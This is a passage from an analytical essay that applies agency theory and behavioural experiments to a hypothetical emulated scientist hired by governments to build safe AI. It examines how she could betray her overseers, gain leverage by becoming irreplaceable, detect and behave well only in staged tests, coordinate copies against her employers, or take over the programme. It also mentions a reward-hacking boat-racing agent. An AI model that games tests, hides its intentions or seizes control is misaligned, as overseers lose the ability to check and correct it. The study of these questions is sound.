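In an example from Rauba and colleagues, the owner of a goldmine can't see whether his miner works hard. If she does, she has a two-in-three chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold, and otherwise she finds $500 worth. If she slacks, her chance of the big find falls to one in three. A fixed wage gives her no reason to work hard, so she slacks. The owner then expects to make $1,000, because in this simplified model she has nowhere else to go and he can set her wage at zero. Suppose he instead pays her $100 for a big find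 and nothing for a small one. Working hard now raises her expected pay by about $33, so she will do it if that more than makes up for the effort. His expected profit rises to about $1,433, even though he still can't see whether she works hard.

The bonus works because the owner can see the gold. The governments want a safe AI from Mara, but they may not find out whether it is safe until it is running, when a mistake could be very hard to undo. Until then, they can observe how fast she works and how convincing her reports are, but rewarding her for those could make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, who spends more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a school may do better to pay a flat salary. If the governments likewise don't reward Mara for visible progress, they weaken her incentives and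 rely more on her conscience.

The governments could try to watch her more closely, but she works at a hundred times human speed, so a supervisor who checks her work every Friday has almost two years of it to check. They can slow her down until they can follow what she does, but they copied her for her speed, and their competitors won't slow down.

The governments would also keep the right to overrule her. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. If only Mara understands the system she is building, the governments have formal authority but she has real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal may do better by staying uninformed, because an agent who expects interference has less reason to learn about the work. Staying uninformed makes the principal's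 promise not to interfere credible. A company might reasonably accept this arrangement with a talented manager, but it would be frightening for the governments to accept it with Mara.

### What the contract leaves out

The governments will have written Mara a contract. A perfect contract would specify what she receives for every action in every possible situation, and it would solve most of these problems. Lawyers and economists have long known that nobody can write one. People don't foresee every situation, and describing those they do foresee takes time and money. Courts can't check some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a point open because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

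Real contracts are therefore incomplete, meaning they don't specify what to do in every case. Suppose that four months in, which is more than thirty years for her, Mara finds a design that could prevent millions of deaths from disease. She would need another calendar year to be confident that it is safe, and a competitor is six months behind. The contract requires her to build safe AI before less careful people build theirs, but she can no longer both be confident that her design is safe and finish first.

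When a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner of the business has the right to decide what to do. Hart and his colleagues concluded that joint profit is highest when the owner is the party whose efforts matter more and can't be written into a contract. If that is the agent, the best solution may be to sell her the firm. She then keeps the gains and bears the losses, so she has good reason to run it well.

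Applied to Mara, this would mean handing her the programme, which the governments were trying to avoid. The theory is about joint profit, so it counts only what the owner and the agent gain. That does little harm when the business is a restaurant, but here several billion people who aren't parties to the deal would have to live with the results.

Mara could also gain power without breaking any promise. The two sides will probably want to revise the contract as they learn more, and the party who is harder to replace does better when they renegotiate. After a few calendar months, nobody else will understand her work. She could then set the terms, and the governments would have to accept them or start again.

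### When incentives are enough

Economists can combine these considerations in one condition. Suppose an opportunity to betray the governments comes up, and let

- *G* be what Mara would gain by a successful betrayal,
- *q* be the chance that the governments catch her in time to stop it,
- *L* be the penalty they then impose,
- *v* be what staying loyal is worth to her, including her salary, her pride in the work and her conscience.

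If she betrays them, she gets *G* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *L* with probability *q*. On average this is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*. If she stays loyal she gets *v*. She stays loyal when *v* is at least as large as the average value of betrayal, which we can rearrange as

*v* + *qL* ≥ (1 − *q*)*G*.

The first case is a small temptation, like the restaurant manager's fish order, with *G* = 10, *L* = 20 and *q* = 0.5. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the expected gain is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Loyalty is the agent's better choice even if *v* is zero, so the governments could hire a complete cynic and she would still be loyal.

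Now suppose the temptation is control of the programme, with *G* = 1000. The penalty is still 20, but Mara is hard to watch, so *q* = 0.1. The expected gain is 0.9 × 1000 = 900 and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so she stays loyal only if *v* is at least 898. Her loyalty now depends almost entirely on her motives. The governments could reduce this dependence by raising the penalty or the chance of detection.

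| Case | *G* | *L* | *q* | Expected gain | Expected penalty | *v* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small temptation | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Control of the programme | 1000 | 20 | 0.1 | 900 | 2 | 898 |
| Same, with double the penalty | 1000 | 40 | 0.1 | 900 | 4 | 896 |
| Same, with double the chance of detection | 1000 | 20 | 0.2 | 800 | 4 | 796 |

Doubling the penalty has little effect. Doubling the chance of catching her helps more, but her loyalty still depends mostly on her character. To make a cynic loyal at these stakes, the governments would have to catch her about 98 percent of the time or impose a penalty of 9,000, nine times the prize.

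Employers often create a large penalty by paying well, so that an employee who loses her job loses a lot. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) works out what wages would deter officials from taking bribes, given the size of the bribe and the chance of detection. Such wages are expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging officials an entrance fee. Deterring bribery this way is practical because a bribe is usually small compared with a career's pay. It can't work for Mara at these odds, because her salary would have to be worth nine times as much as control of the programme, and the programme pays her salary.

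The condition also treats *q* and *L* as separate numbers, following a tradition that Gary Becker began in 1968. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on the economics of law enforcement, links them in a model. In that model, a heavier fine narrows the range of monitoring that the authorities can carry out, so crime can rise. Something similar might happen here for a simpler reason. If the only penalty were deleting Mara, an official with a vague suspicion might hesitate to report it.

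*G* can also be high for unselfish reasons. Suppose Mara becomes convinced that the governments will use her AI to crush their opponents. If she cares about those people, taking over the programme is worth far more to her than it would be to a thief. Kindness raises both *v* and *G*, and it could easily raise *G* more. In this case she would stay loyal only if she respected the governments' right to make the decision, even a bad one, and the vetting might not have looked for that. Dearnaley similarly fears that even a very moral upload could become an autocrat who manages everyone's life for their own good.

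*v* can also change. Herd thinks that pursuing power corrupts people more than having it does, and that an average person who was simply given unlimited power would feel safe and become more generous. Dearnaley agrees that such a person would probably begin well, but expects her to get worse after about ten years, and is very pessimistic about what she would be like after twenty or thirty. Both views are guesses, but if Dearnaley is right, the emulated Mara would start to get worse after about ten years of her own time, which is about five weeks of calendar time.

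### Whether a cleverer agent is a worse one

Robin Hanson thinks it matters that the condition doesn't refer directly to intelligence. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argued against the fear that people will end up catastrophically worse off as their AI agents become more capable. He wrote that economists have studied agency problems extensively and haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king would do better with stupid advisers.

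Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that economists mostly study agents who work under courts and police, so their results apply only where someone can punish the agent. He cited real child kings as examples. Richard III, who was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, who was ten, ruled the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him.

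A commenter objected that Armstrong had cherry-picked his cases. To show that a gap in ability is dangerous, he would have to show that advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. The objection is fair and weakens the examples as evidence about intelligence, but the point about punishment still holds. Another commenter noted that if every agent in the models is perfectly rational, the models can't show what happens as agents get smarter.

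Hanson's qualifier "all else equal" also matters a great deal in Mara's case. He listed things that do make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with each other. Mara's speed hides her actions, and her expertise makes her hard to replace. If the governments run several copies of her, the copies may coordinate very easily. Even if Hanson is right that intelligence by itself does no harm, emulated Mara would still be unusually hard to manage.

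### What a human agent does better

Mara looks risky compared with a perfectly loyal employee, as any real person would. But she looks much better than the governments' alternative, a powerful optimizer that took its goal literally.

Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a formula that scores each action in each situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete contracts, because designers can't cover every situation, just as lawyers can't when they write contracts. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program scored highly by circling the targets and never finishing the race. The paper treats this kind of failure as routine, because a machine that follows its reward function literally does badly in situations the function doesn't cover.

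They borrow an example from other AI researchers. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A woman hired to carry the boxes and paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases.

A worker paid to carry boxes would avoid breaking a vase in her path, even if her contract didn't mention it, because she reads the contract as part of a society whose laws and customs supply the unwritten terms. She would also know when those terms change. If the boxes held equipment for trauma patients and she was running out of time, she would let the vase break, unless perhaps it was sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think nobody could write all this into a machine as a list of norms, because norms vary so much between places and situations.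 They want machines that can read a community's norms as people do. Children begin to understand at two or three that rules depend on context.

An emulation would have this ability from the start. One forgotten clause could be fatal with a literal optimizer, but if the governments forgot many clauses in Mara's instructions, she would fill in most of them correctly or ask. The governments could also give her instructions short enough for everyone to read and agree on.

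But the same account explains why the gain is limited. The woman carrying boxes avoids the vase partly because, if she broke it, her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, other people might refuse to hire her, and she would feel ashamed. All of these penalties except shame depend on other people being able to punish her. If emulated Mara became powerful enough to ignore those penalties, she would still understand that the vase mattered, but only her sense of shame would be left to make her care, and it is already part of *v*.

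Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note that machines have an advantage over human agents, who have aims of their own. A designer chooses a machine's aims, so in principle the two can share a goal. In practice, their goals differ whenever the designer states a goal other than the one intended.

### Agents and stewards

The argument so far leaves open how large *v* is likely to be. Many economists assume in their models that it is small, since a contract that works for a selfish employee should work for anyone. *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson, 1997) compares agency theory, which makes this assumption, with stewardship theory. In its description, agency theory depicts subordinates as individualistic, opportunistic and self-serving, while stewardship theory, which draws on psychology and sociology, depicts them as trustworthy people who put the organisation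 first. The paper tries to reconcile the two by proposing that the right theory depends on the psychology of the particular manager and on the situation she works in.

Agency theorists and stewardship theorists disagree about whether a company's chief executive should also chair its board. Agency theorists want different people in the two jobs so that the board can protect shareholders. Stewardship theorists think shareholders do better when one person holds both. *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory*, an earlier paper by Donaldson and Davis, tested this and found no support for agency theory and some for stewardship theory.

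This is encouraging but weak evidence about Mara. A chief executive who also chairs the board still answers to auditors, courts and shareholders who can sell, so good results might come from her loyalty or from the checks that remain. She also can't gain anything like control of the world's most advanced AI by cheating. Experimenters have tried to measure directly how many people stay honest when they are unobserved or powerful.

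Mara may have exactly the character that Davis and colleagues describe, and her investigators thought she did, but her situation would be unlike that of any manager Davis and colleagues had in mind. If the governments wrongly treat her as an opportunist, they will lose some speed and she may resent it, but if they wrongly treat her as a steward, they could lose the programme.

In an ordinary office the second mistake does little harm, so it makes sense to trust people until they give some reason not to. The governments could treat Mara that way in small matters, letting her choose her methods and run her laboratory as she likes, and keep their controls for the few decisions that could give her power over the whole programme. *G* is largest for those decisions, and even with good controls their outcome depends mostly on *v*.

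## What copying, testing and resetting the agent would change

The governments could try to measure *v* by experiment, though they can't read it off Mara's scan. An employer can test a new clerk by leaving cash on a desk, but afterwards she may be on her guard. If the clerk is software, he can save her state beforehand and restore it after the test, so that she remembers none of it. He can then repeat the test, changing the sum or the chance of detection, until he finds the point at which she takes the money.

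*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes other ways an employer could use a saved state. Every copy begins with the motives and loyalties in that state, so the employer could test some copies and give the real work to others. He could put the test copies through long psychological tests and staged situations, and watch their software directly as they made decisions. He could then start every task from the state he had vetted. Copies might change as they had new experiences, so he could ask them to agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had changed much.

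Shulman thought employers would want to do much of this just to raise output. People work much worse when they are tired or bored. An employer could save a worker's state when she was freshest, copy it for each job that took less than an hour, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over.

### What a test can find out

*Uploading Brain into Computer* lists a suitable age and no brain injury or mental disorder among the requirements for a first candidate. A doctor can check those, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a person would abuse great power.

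Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of the candidates for Mara's job would abuse it, and that a test catches 60 percent of those and passes everyone else. Of 1,000 candidates, 50 would abuse the job. The test catches 30 of them and passes the remaining 20, along with the other 950 candidates. So 20 of the 970 who pass, about 2.1 percent, would abuse the job. The test more than halves the risk, but about one in fifty is still high for a job like Mara's.

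Copying lets the governments repeat the test, but how much that helps depends on why the test missed those 20 people. If a bad candidate misbehaves in 60 percent of runs, depending on her mood and how the scene unfolds, five independent runs would miss only about 1 percent of bad candidates. But some people may behave well in every staged scene and badly only when the power is real. Every copy of such a person would pass, so the governments would learn no more from a thousand runs than from one.

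| Assumption about the test | Bad candidates who pass | Abusers among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 40% | 2.1% |
| Five tests, each with its own 60% chance of catching her | 1% | 0.05% |
| Five tests that all miss the same people | 40% | 2.1% |
| Any number of tests, if one bad candidate in ten always passes | At least 10% | At least 0.5% |

If the test sometimes fails good candidates, repeating it would also reject more of them. If each run wrongly rejected 5 percent, five independent runs would together reject about 23 percent.

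Some bad candidates would probably always pass. Mara knows that she is an emulation and that the governments test emulations. If the safeguards fail and she finds herself in control of the programme, she will suspect a test and behave well whether she is loyal or merely careful. The testers can make her less suspicious by staging something more ordinary, but then they learn only how she handles ordinary temptations. They could watch ten years of her life in about five weeks, which nobody testing a human can do, but they would have to keep up the illusion for all ten years, with ministers, rivals and a daughter who all behaved convincingly. They would also have to guess what controlling the world's most advanced AI is like, since nobody has done it.

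Mara's suspicion that she is being tested has some value in itself. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a safeguard in which a company keeps an emulation from ever being quite certain whether she is still in a test. A calculating Mara might then let a real opportunity pass because it looked staged, which would be like raising *q* in the deterrence condition. But the more power she had, the more easily she could find out whether she was in a test. With full control of the programme's computers, she could probably check whether the world outside them was real.

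### A hundred people or a hundred copies

If the governments now need a staff of 100, they could appoint 100 different people who passed the test, or 100 copies of one person who passed. On average, about two of the hundred would abuse their position in either case. But if the copies all behave alike, there is about a 2% chance that all of them would abuse it and a 98% chance that none would, whereas among 100 different people a few abusers would be likely.

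If each person independently has a 2.1 percent chance of being bad, the chance that at least one of 100 different people is bad is 1 − 0.979¹⁰⁰, or about 88 percent. The chance that more than ten are bad is below one in 100,000, and a bad majority is too unlikely to plan for. With 100 copies of one person, there is about a 98 percent chance that none is bad and a 2.1 percent chance that all are.

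Which staff is safer depends on what one bad employee can do. If any employee could steal a dangerous design alone, the governments should prefer the copies, because the chance of having a thief on staff is 2.1 percent with copies and 88 percent with different people. If the work needs several people to agree, they should prefer different people. When two employees must approve each release, the chance that both are bad is about 0.04 percent for two different people and still 2.1 percent for two copies. A second Mara might catch the first one's arithmetic mistakes, but she would not be a check on the first one's character.

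The figures for different people depend on their faults being unrelated. A hundred people who were selected the same way, live on the same servers and talk mostly to each other might all accept the same bad argument at about the same time, which would make them nearly as risky as a hundred copies of one person.

### Starting again from the vetted state

The governments could also limit how far emulated Mara changes by resetting her to the snapshot after each month of her own time. At her speed, they would delete and restart her about 1,200 times in a calendar year.

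Each new copy of Mara would wake up with no memory of the work and would have to read her predecessors' notes. That would be easy at first, but by December she would have a month to absorb about ninety years of notes. For long jobs, Shulman proposes taking a new snapshot once the worker has learned what the job requires. But Mara would form opinions about the project's purpose over the same years that she learned about the project, so the new snapshot would include those opinions too. The governments would have to vet her again, with a test that has the same weaknesses as before.

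The notes could also pass on the drift that the resets are meant to remove. If a copy came to distrust the governments and wrote down her reasons, the next copy would be unusually likely to find them convincing, because she has the same mind and good reason to trust the writer.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argued that an organisation made of brief copies of one central emulation would innovate less. Copies who adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy who is best on average across those jobs may be much worse at each one than a specialist.

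This matters little if the job is to guard a door or check code for a known kind of bug. Nobody can slowly befriend or corrupt a guard who begins every shift from the same state. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest a digital inspector who would search a private computer, report whether she found any crime, and then discard her memories so that no private information got out. Resetting works well for such jobs but badly for research, which is what the governments hired Mara to do.

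### Superorganisms

An employee who accepts deletion every month needs an unusual attitude to her own survival. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice herself for the group's shared aims.

Shulman thinks some people already have the necessary views. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection to a future person. Someone who agrees might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. He admits that the question covers only a person's successors, not copies who exist alongside her. But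 a soldier who would die for her country once might do it any number of times if other copies could take over her projects. Even a woman who cared only about her own future selves would want them to care about each other, because she cares about all of them.

Shulman thinks competition would favour such people. If anyone could copy a skilled emulation for the price of the hardware, employers would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of running one. A line of emulations with slightly higher output could then outbid the others for computer time, and the others couldn't afford to run. Emulations who accept copying and deletion produce more, so he expects them to become most of the population in an unregulated market. *Superintelligence 18*, a post summarising part of Bostrom's book, mentions the possibility that digital workers would be much like slaves, selected for liking their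 situation.

A country could forbid all this, but Shulman thinks an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks, so a country with a ban would soon be unable to resist one without. He also expects superorganisms to take greater risks in war. Suppose that whichever of two powers strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90 percent of its own people to retaliation. Ordinary citizens would see a 90 percent chance of death, while members of a superorganism would see losses they could replace once they had built new hardware. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point", though she thinks it may help people build safe AI.

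The same methods could produce a government of extraordinary reach. Officials could copy one saved state billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with perhaps one officer for every other resident, and replace each copy after a short period of work so that its loyalty didn't waver. Such a government would not depend, as human rulers do, on helpers who might refuse an order. Shulman points out that it could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but could also impose permanent totalitarianism.

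Copying and resetting emulations could also make treaties work between countries that distrust each other. Each country would contribute copies from its own lineage to joint inspection teams. Any member could raise the alarm, and the inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would leave no room for codes. If the inspectors were regularly reset to earlier saved copies, a country could admit them without worrying that they would take its military secrets home. Shulman thinks emulations could form a single world authority this way more easily than people expect. That raises the chance that somebody with terrible values ends up in charge of everything, but also the chance that the world escapes a competition in which emulations must adopt every advantageous change, even one that makes them lose their sanity or values. He would therefore select, test and cultivate the first emulations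 carefully.

Hanson doubted that shared values are as easy to maintain or as useful as Shulman supposes. Winning species and organisations often enforce loyalty within a single body or team, but achieve much less of it across a species or nation. Parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances tend to develop different values, and finding and removing the differences may take a great deal of effort. Even people with exactly the same values can coordinate badly. Evolution has already fitted human minds to loyal teams, so pushing them further towards total loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Most of the gains that Shulman describes are also available through property, contracts and trade. For example, an emulation could agree before her creation that she will start with certain resources and that her life will end when she can't pay for it. On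 Hanson's account, groups of emulations might be somewhat larger and closer than today's firms, but the argument doesn't show that they would reach the size of a civilisation.

Hanson has the better case on size, since Shulman gives little reason to think that copies would stay loyal to one another after specialising on a large scale. But Hanson's point about contracts assumes a state that enforces them, and Shulman is most worried about rival states and who controls the police. A small group of loyal copies in control of the state or the police could be enough for a tyranny, however the rest of the economy was organised.

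The governments would gain less from a superorganism than it may seem, because its members serve the aims they share, which here are Mara's. Her copies would be as loyal as she is, so if she were disloyal, the governments would have a hundred opponents who cooperated well and weren't afraid of deletion, the heaviest penalty available. A commenter under Hanson's post observed that sharing values isn't enough, since copies who all put the individual first would be no better at self-sacrifice than anyone else. Some of Mara's values do put the individual first. For example, each copy would want to be the one at her daughter's graduation.

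### Stolen copies

All these measures assume that the governments control the computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, 2014) concluded that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

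A thief who steals a copy of Mara becomes her principal in practice, whether or not she agrees, because he decides when she runs and what she sees. Her employers would notice if a human scientist were kidnapped, but copying a file leaves the original in place. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that emulations could be illicitly copied without any way to detect it. Bostrom and Shulman compare this kind of piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking. They also think it could make war more tempting, because an invader who hacks a digital population and leaves the hardware intact can take its output, whereas massacring a population destroys what it produces.

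Mara's good character would protect her only a little, because the thief can copy and reset her just as her testers could. He can tell a copy that he is the minister and that the programme has moved to a new building. If she doesn't believe him, he deletes her and tries another story on a fresh copy. If each story has one chance in a thousand of working, he has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works within a thousand attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance within five thousand. He can then use that story on as many copies as he can run.

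The governments make theft easier by running their own tests, since each computer that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research on emulation if the computers can be made secure, but warn that openness may be more dangerous if they can't. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived early, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. On that reasoning, hardware improvements before the first emulation add to the danger.

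### What testing and deletion do to the copies

Bradley and Saad ask what this process would be like for the emulated person. They imagine a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation, Emma, by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then trains her for millions of subjective years. The company repeatedly deceives her into thinking she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. After each bad choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It also puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether her goals survive them.

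They list ten ways in which this wrongs Emma: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Doing any of these to an ordinary adult would be a serious wrong. They claim that aligning such a mind ethically would be very hard, though not necessarily impossible, because several of these wrongs seem to be part of the method. For example, a company can't learn how an emulation behaves unobserved if she knows she is being watched.

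Mara's case is better than Emma's in some ways. Her employers don't need to build her character by trial and error, so they could avoid most of the brainwashing. She also agreed to the scan and could have agreed to the tests. Bradley and Saad point out that nobody could obtain Emma's consent to being shaped into someone who consents. Every copy of Mara, however, would remember saying yes. But volunteers can normally withdraw, and a copy who doesn't know she is in a test can't ask to leave it. Bradley and Saad also note that doctors demand stronger evidence of informed consent when a procedure benefits somebody else, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. Bostrom and Shulman add that consent protects people poorly when an unusually compliant person can copy herself in large numbers to meet demand.

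Deletion is harder to judge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that while other copies exist, deleting one "seems at worst like property damage", because somebody can restore it from a backup. Bradley and Saad think that each deleted copy of Emma was plausibly a distinct person whom the company destroyed. The backup argument is strongest for a copy who has existed for ten minutes, since almost everything in her mind survives elsewhere. It is much weaker for a copy who has worked for a month, made friends with other copies and changed her mind about something important, because no backup includes those changes. The governments want to delete copies because the copies have begun to differ from the snapshot, and the more a copy differs, the more she loses by being deleted.

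Bradley and Saad argue that, on present evidence, it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's below 1 percent, and that even a 1 percent chance is enough to require a justification. This is their reply to the objection that a program has no experiences and so loses nothing. If there is a 1 percent chance that each deletion is as bad as a death, then a year of monthly resets is equivalent, on average, to about 0.12 deaths.

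The governments would probably justify themselves by arguing that less careful competitors will otherwise build dangerous AI first. Bradley and Saad accept that the ethics of technological races are difficult, but they observe that every competitor can make this argument, so it helps to create the race it relies on.

Mistreating the copies could also make Mara less safe. Her loyalty rests partly on her conscience and her pride in the work, and both might suffer if she learned that her employers had deceived and deleted thousands of people who remembered her childhood. The governments could hide it from her, but that would be another deception she might discover. They could choose somebody who doesn't mind being copied and deleted this way, but they would then be selecting for an unusual view of death as well as for good character.

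They could also store the copies instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping the saved states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, once strict safety measures are no longer needed. The governments could then end a test without depriving the copy of a future. Bradley and Saad object that backups add to the number of people whom the company may have been wrong to create, and ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups. Chomanski thinks that emulations would be safer under several competing institutions than under a single authority, partly because a person is less vulnerable when more than one provider can give her what she needs to live. But each institution that could shelter Mara would need a copy of her, and a thief would need to break into only one of them.

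## Experiments on people given power or secrecy

Mara's loyalty depends heavily on *v*, what staying loyal is worth to her. Nobody has run an experiment to measure *v* in an emulated person, but economists and psychologists have run many experiments on ordinary people, and some of these measure something close to it. In these experiments, volunteers can make money by lying or by taking it from others, without being punished. With no chance of detection, the deterrence condition reduces to *v* ≥ *G*, so a volunteer stays honest only if honesty is worth at least as much to her as the money.

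### Lying when nobody can check

Suppose a volunteer rolls a die that only she can see, reports the number, and gets a dollar for each spot. The experimenters can't tell whether she lied, but they can estimate how much a large group exaggerated by comparing its reports with the results expected from a fair die. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the die example, volunteers would earn $3.50 on average if they were honest and $6 if they always reported a six, so people who gave up three-quarters of the difference would earn a little over $4.10.

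Someone who cared only about money would always report a six, so most people's *v* is clearly above zero. But the average doesn't show how the lying is spread. Perhaps one volunteer in four lied as much as possible and the others told the truth, or perhaps nearly everyone exaggerated a little. In the first case, the governments would want a candidate from the honest majority, but they couldn't identify her from the reported rolls, because an honest volunteer who rolls a six gives the same report as a liar.

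Several other studies have found that behaviour in this task correlates well with cheating outside the laboratory, so the result probably isn't limited to dice. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people hold back from lying mainly because they want to be honest and want to be seen as honest. A candidate who wanted only to be seen as honest would do very well in two years of vetting, but much of her *v* would disappear once she worked too fast for anyone to follow.

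The governments couldn't easily use the dice test on emulated Mara, because the die in her room would be software. Her testers could see every roll, and she would know it.

People also cheat more readily when their cheating helps someone deserving. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports a study whose plans were published before data collection. It compared the effect of having a dishonest partner with the effect of an arrangement in which the volunteer's cheating also brought money to a charity. The charity had the larger effect. The paper suggests that a good cause can serve as an excuse for people who also profit themselves. If this carries over to Mara, she would be more likely to cheat when doing so also cured a disease than when offered a plain bribe.

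### Cooperating with a near-copy

Emulated Mara might spend much of her time working with other copies of herself, and identical twins are the nearest thing to copies that anyone has studied. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged ten to eighty-two, play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both players do well if both cooperate and badly if neither does, but each can do better still by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and were better at keeping it up.

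Copies of Mara would share her memories as well as her genes, but they would not necessarily cooperate more than identical twins do. Identical twins may cooperate because they are close friends, and Segal and Hershberger looked at social closeness and similar IQ as possible explanations. Two copies of Mara who started running this morning would share a childhood but have no experience of dealing with each other.

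More cooperation would not clearly be good for the governments either. Twins who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma harm nobody else, but copies of Mara could cooperate against their employers.

Identical twins also resemble each other in what they consider fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* describes a study in which researchers found the smallest offer each twin would accept. The average was about five dollars, or a third of the pot. An identical twin's minimum helped predict the other's, but a fraternal twin's didn't. The researchers attributed at least 40 percent of the variation to genes.

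So part of a person's sense of fairness seems stable enough for a vetting board to find and engineers to copy. But the study measured how people react when others treat them unfairly, and someone who turns down an unfair offer might still make one when she holds the money.

### Leaders with more followers and more options

The twins and the dice-rollers had no authority over anyone. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of authority in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one decision about money. The default paid the leader 220 points and her follower 190. She could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points and make the follower lose 60.

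Some leaders had three followers, who split the loss of 60 between them. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and took 180 in total from her followers. Every selfish choice took more from the followers than it gave the leader. The followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew which followers had which leader.

The table gives the estimated share of leaders who chose one of the selfish options.

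| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked the participants which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81 percent said the default, 16 percent the generous option and 3 percent the selfish one, and everybody saw these results before the game began. Then 168 leaders each made fifteen decisions in three stages of five, starting with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and in the third they also got the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and the same three options throughout. A selfish choice was worth about a dollar to the leader, and the very selfish one about three dollars.

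Almost every leader had said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't choose the selfish option. Among the leaders with extra power, 67 of 72 had said this, and 13 of those 67 avoided the selfish option throughout the last two stages. In the other group, 94 of 96 had said it, and 44 of those 94 avoided the option. The extra power made a large difference, but more than half of the ordinary leaders who had stated the rule also broke it at least once, for a dollar each time. Mara's investigators would therefore learn very little by asking her what a responsible leader would do.

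The estimated chance that a leader with extra power chose selfishly in all five decisions was 20 percent in the first stage, 25 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third. For the others it stayed between 13 and 15 percent, so fifteen rounds of temptation alone didn't make people more selfish.

Leaders who had scored high on a personality test for honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but power made them more selfish at about the same rate as everyone else. The researchers had expected honesty to protect against this effect, and wrote that honest leaders "rather easily changed their moral perspectives once they got a taste of power". This would be bad news for the governments, because a test of Mara's honesty would mostly show how she would behave at first.

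Testosterone better predicted how people changed. Bendahan and colleagues measured it from saliva, and it stayed fairly stable over several weeks. In their model, power increased selfish choices more than twice as steeply in leaders with high testosterone as in leaders with low testosterone. Mead (2018) proposed that this happens because power increases narcissism most in people with high testosterone. A stable trait that can be measured from saliva would be useful to a vetting board, but a sample of 168 business students with an average age of 21 is weak grounds for rejecting anyone. It also isn't obvious what an emulated person's testosterone level would be.

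### Whether power changes people or reveals them

These results have two possible explanations. Power may change what people care about, or it may let them act on what they cared about all along. Bendahan and colleagues favour change, and they set out their reasoning in a formula. Suppose a leader starts with *L* and can take an amount *x*, each unit of which is worth *l* to her. Other people accept amounts up to *n*, and her conscience makes her pay a cost *c* for each unit beyond that. Her satisfaction is then

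*U*(*x*) = *L* + *lx* − *c* · max(*x* − *n*, 0).

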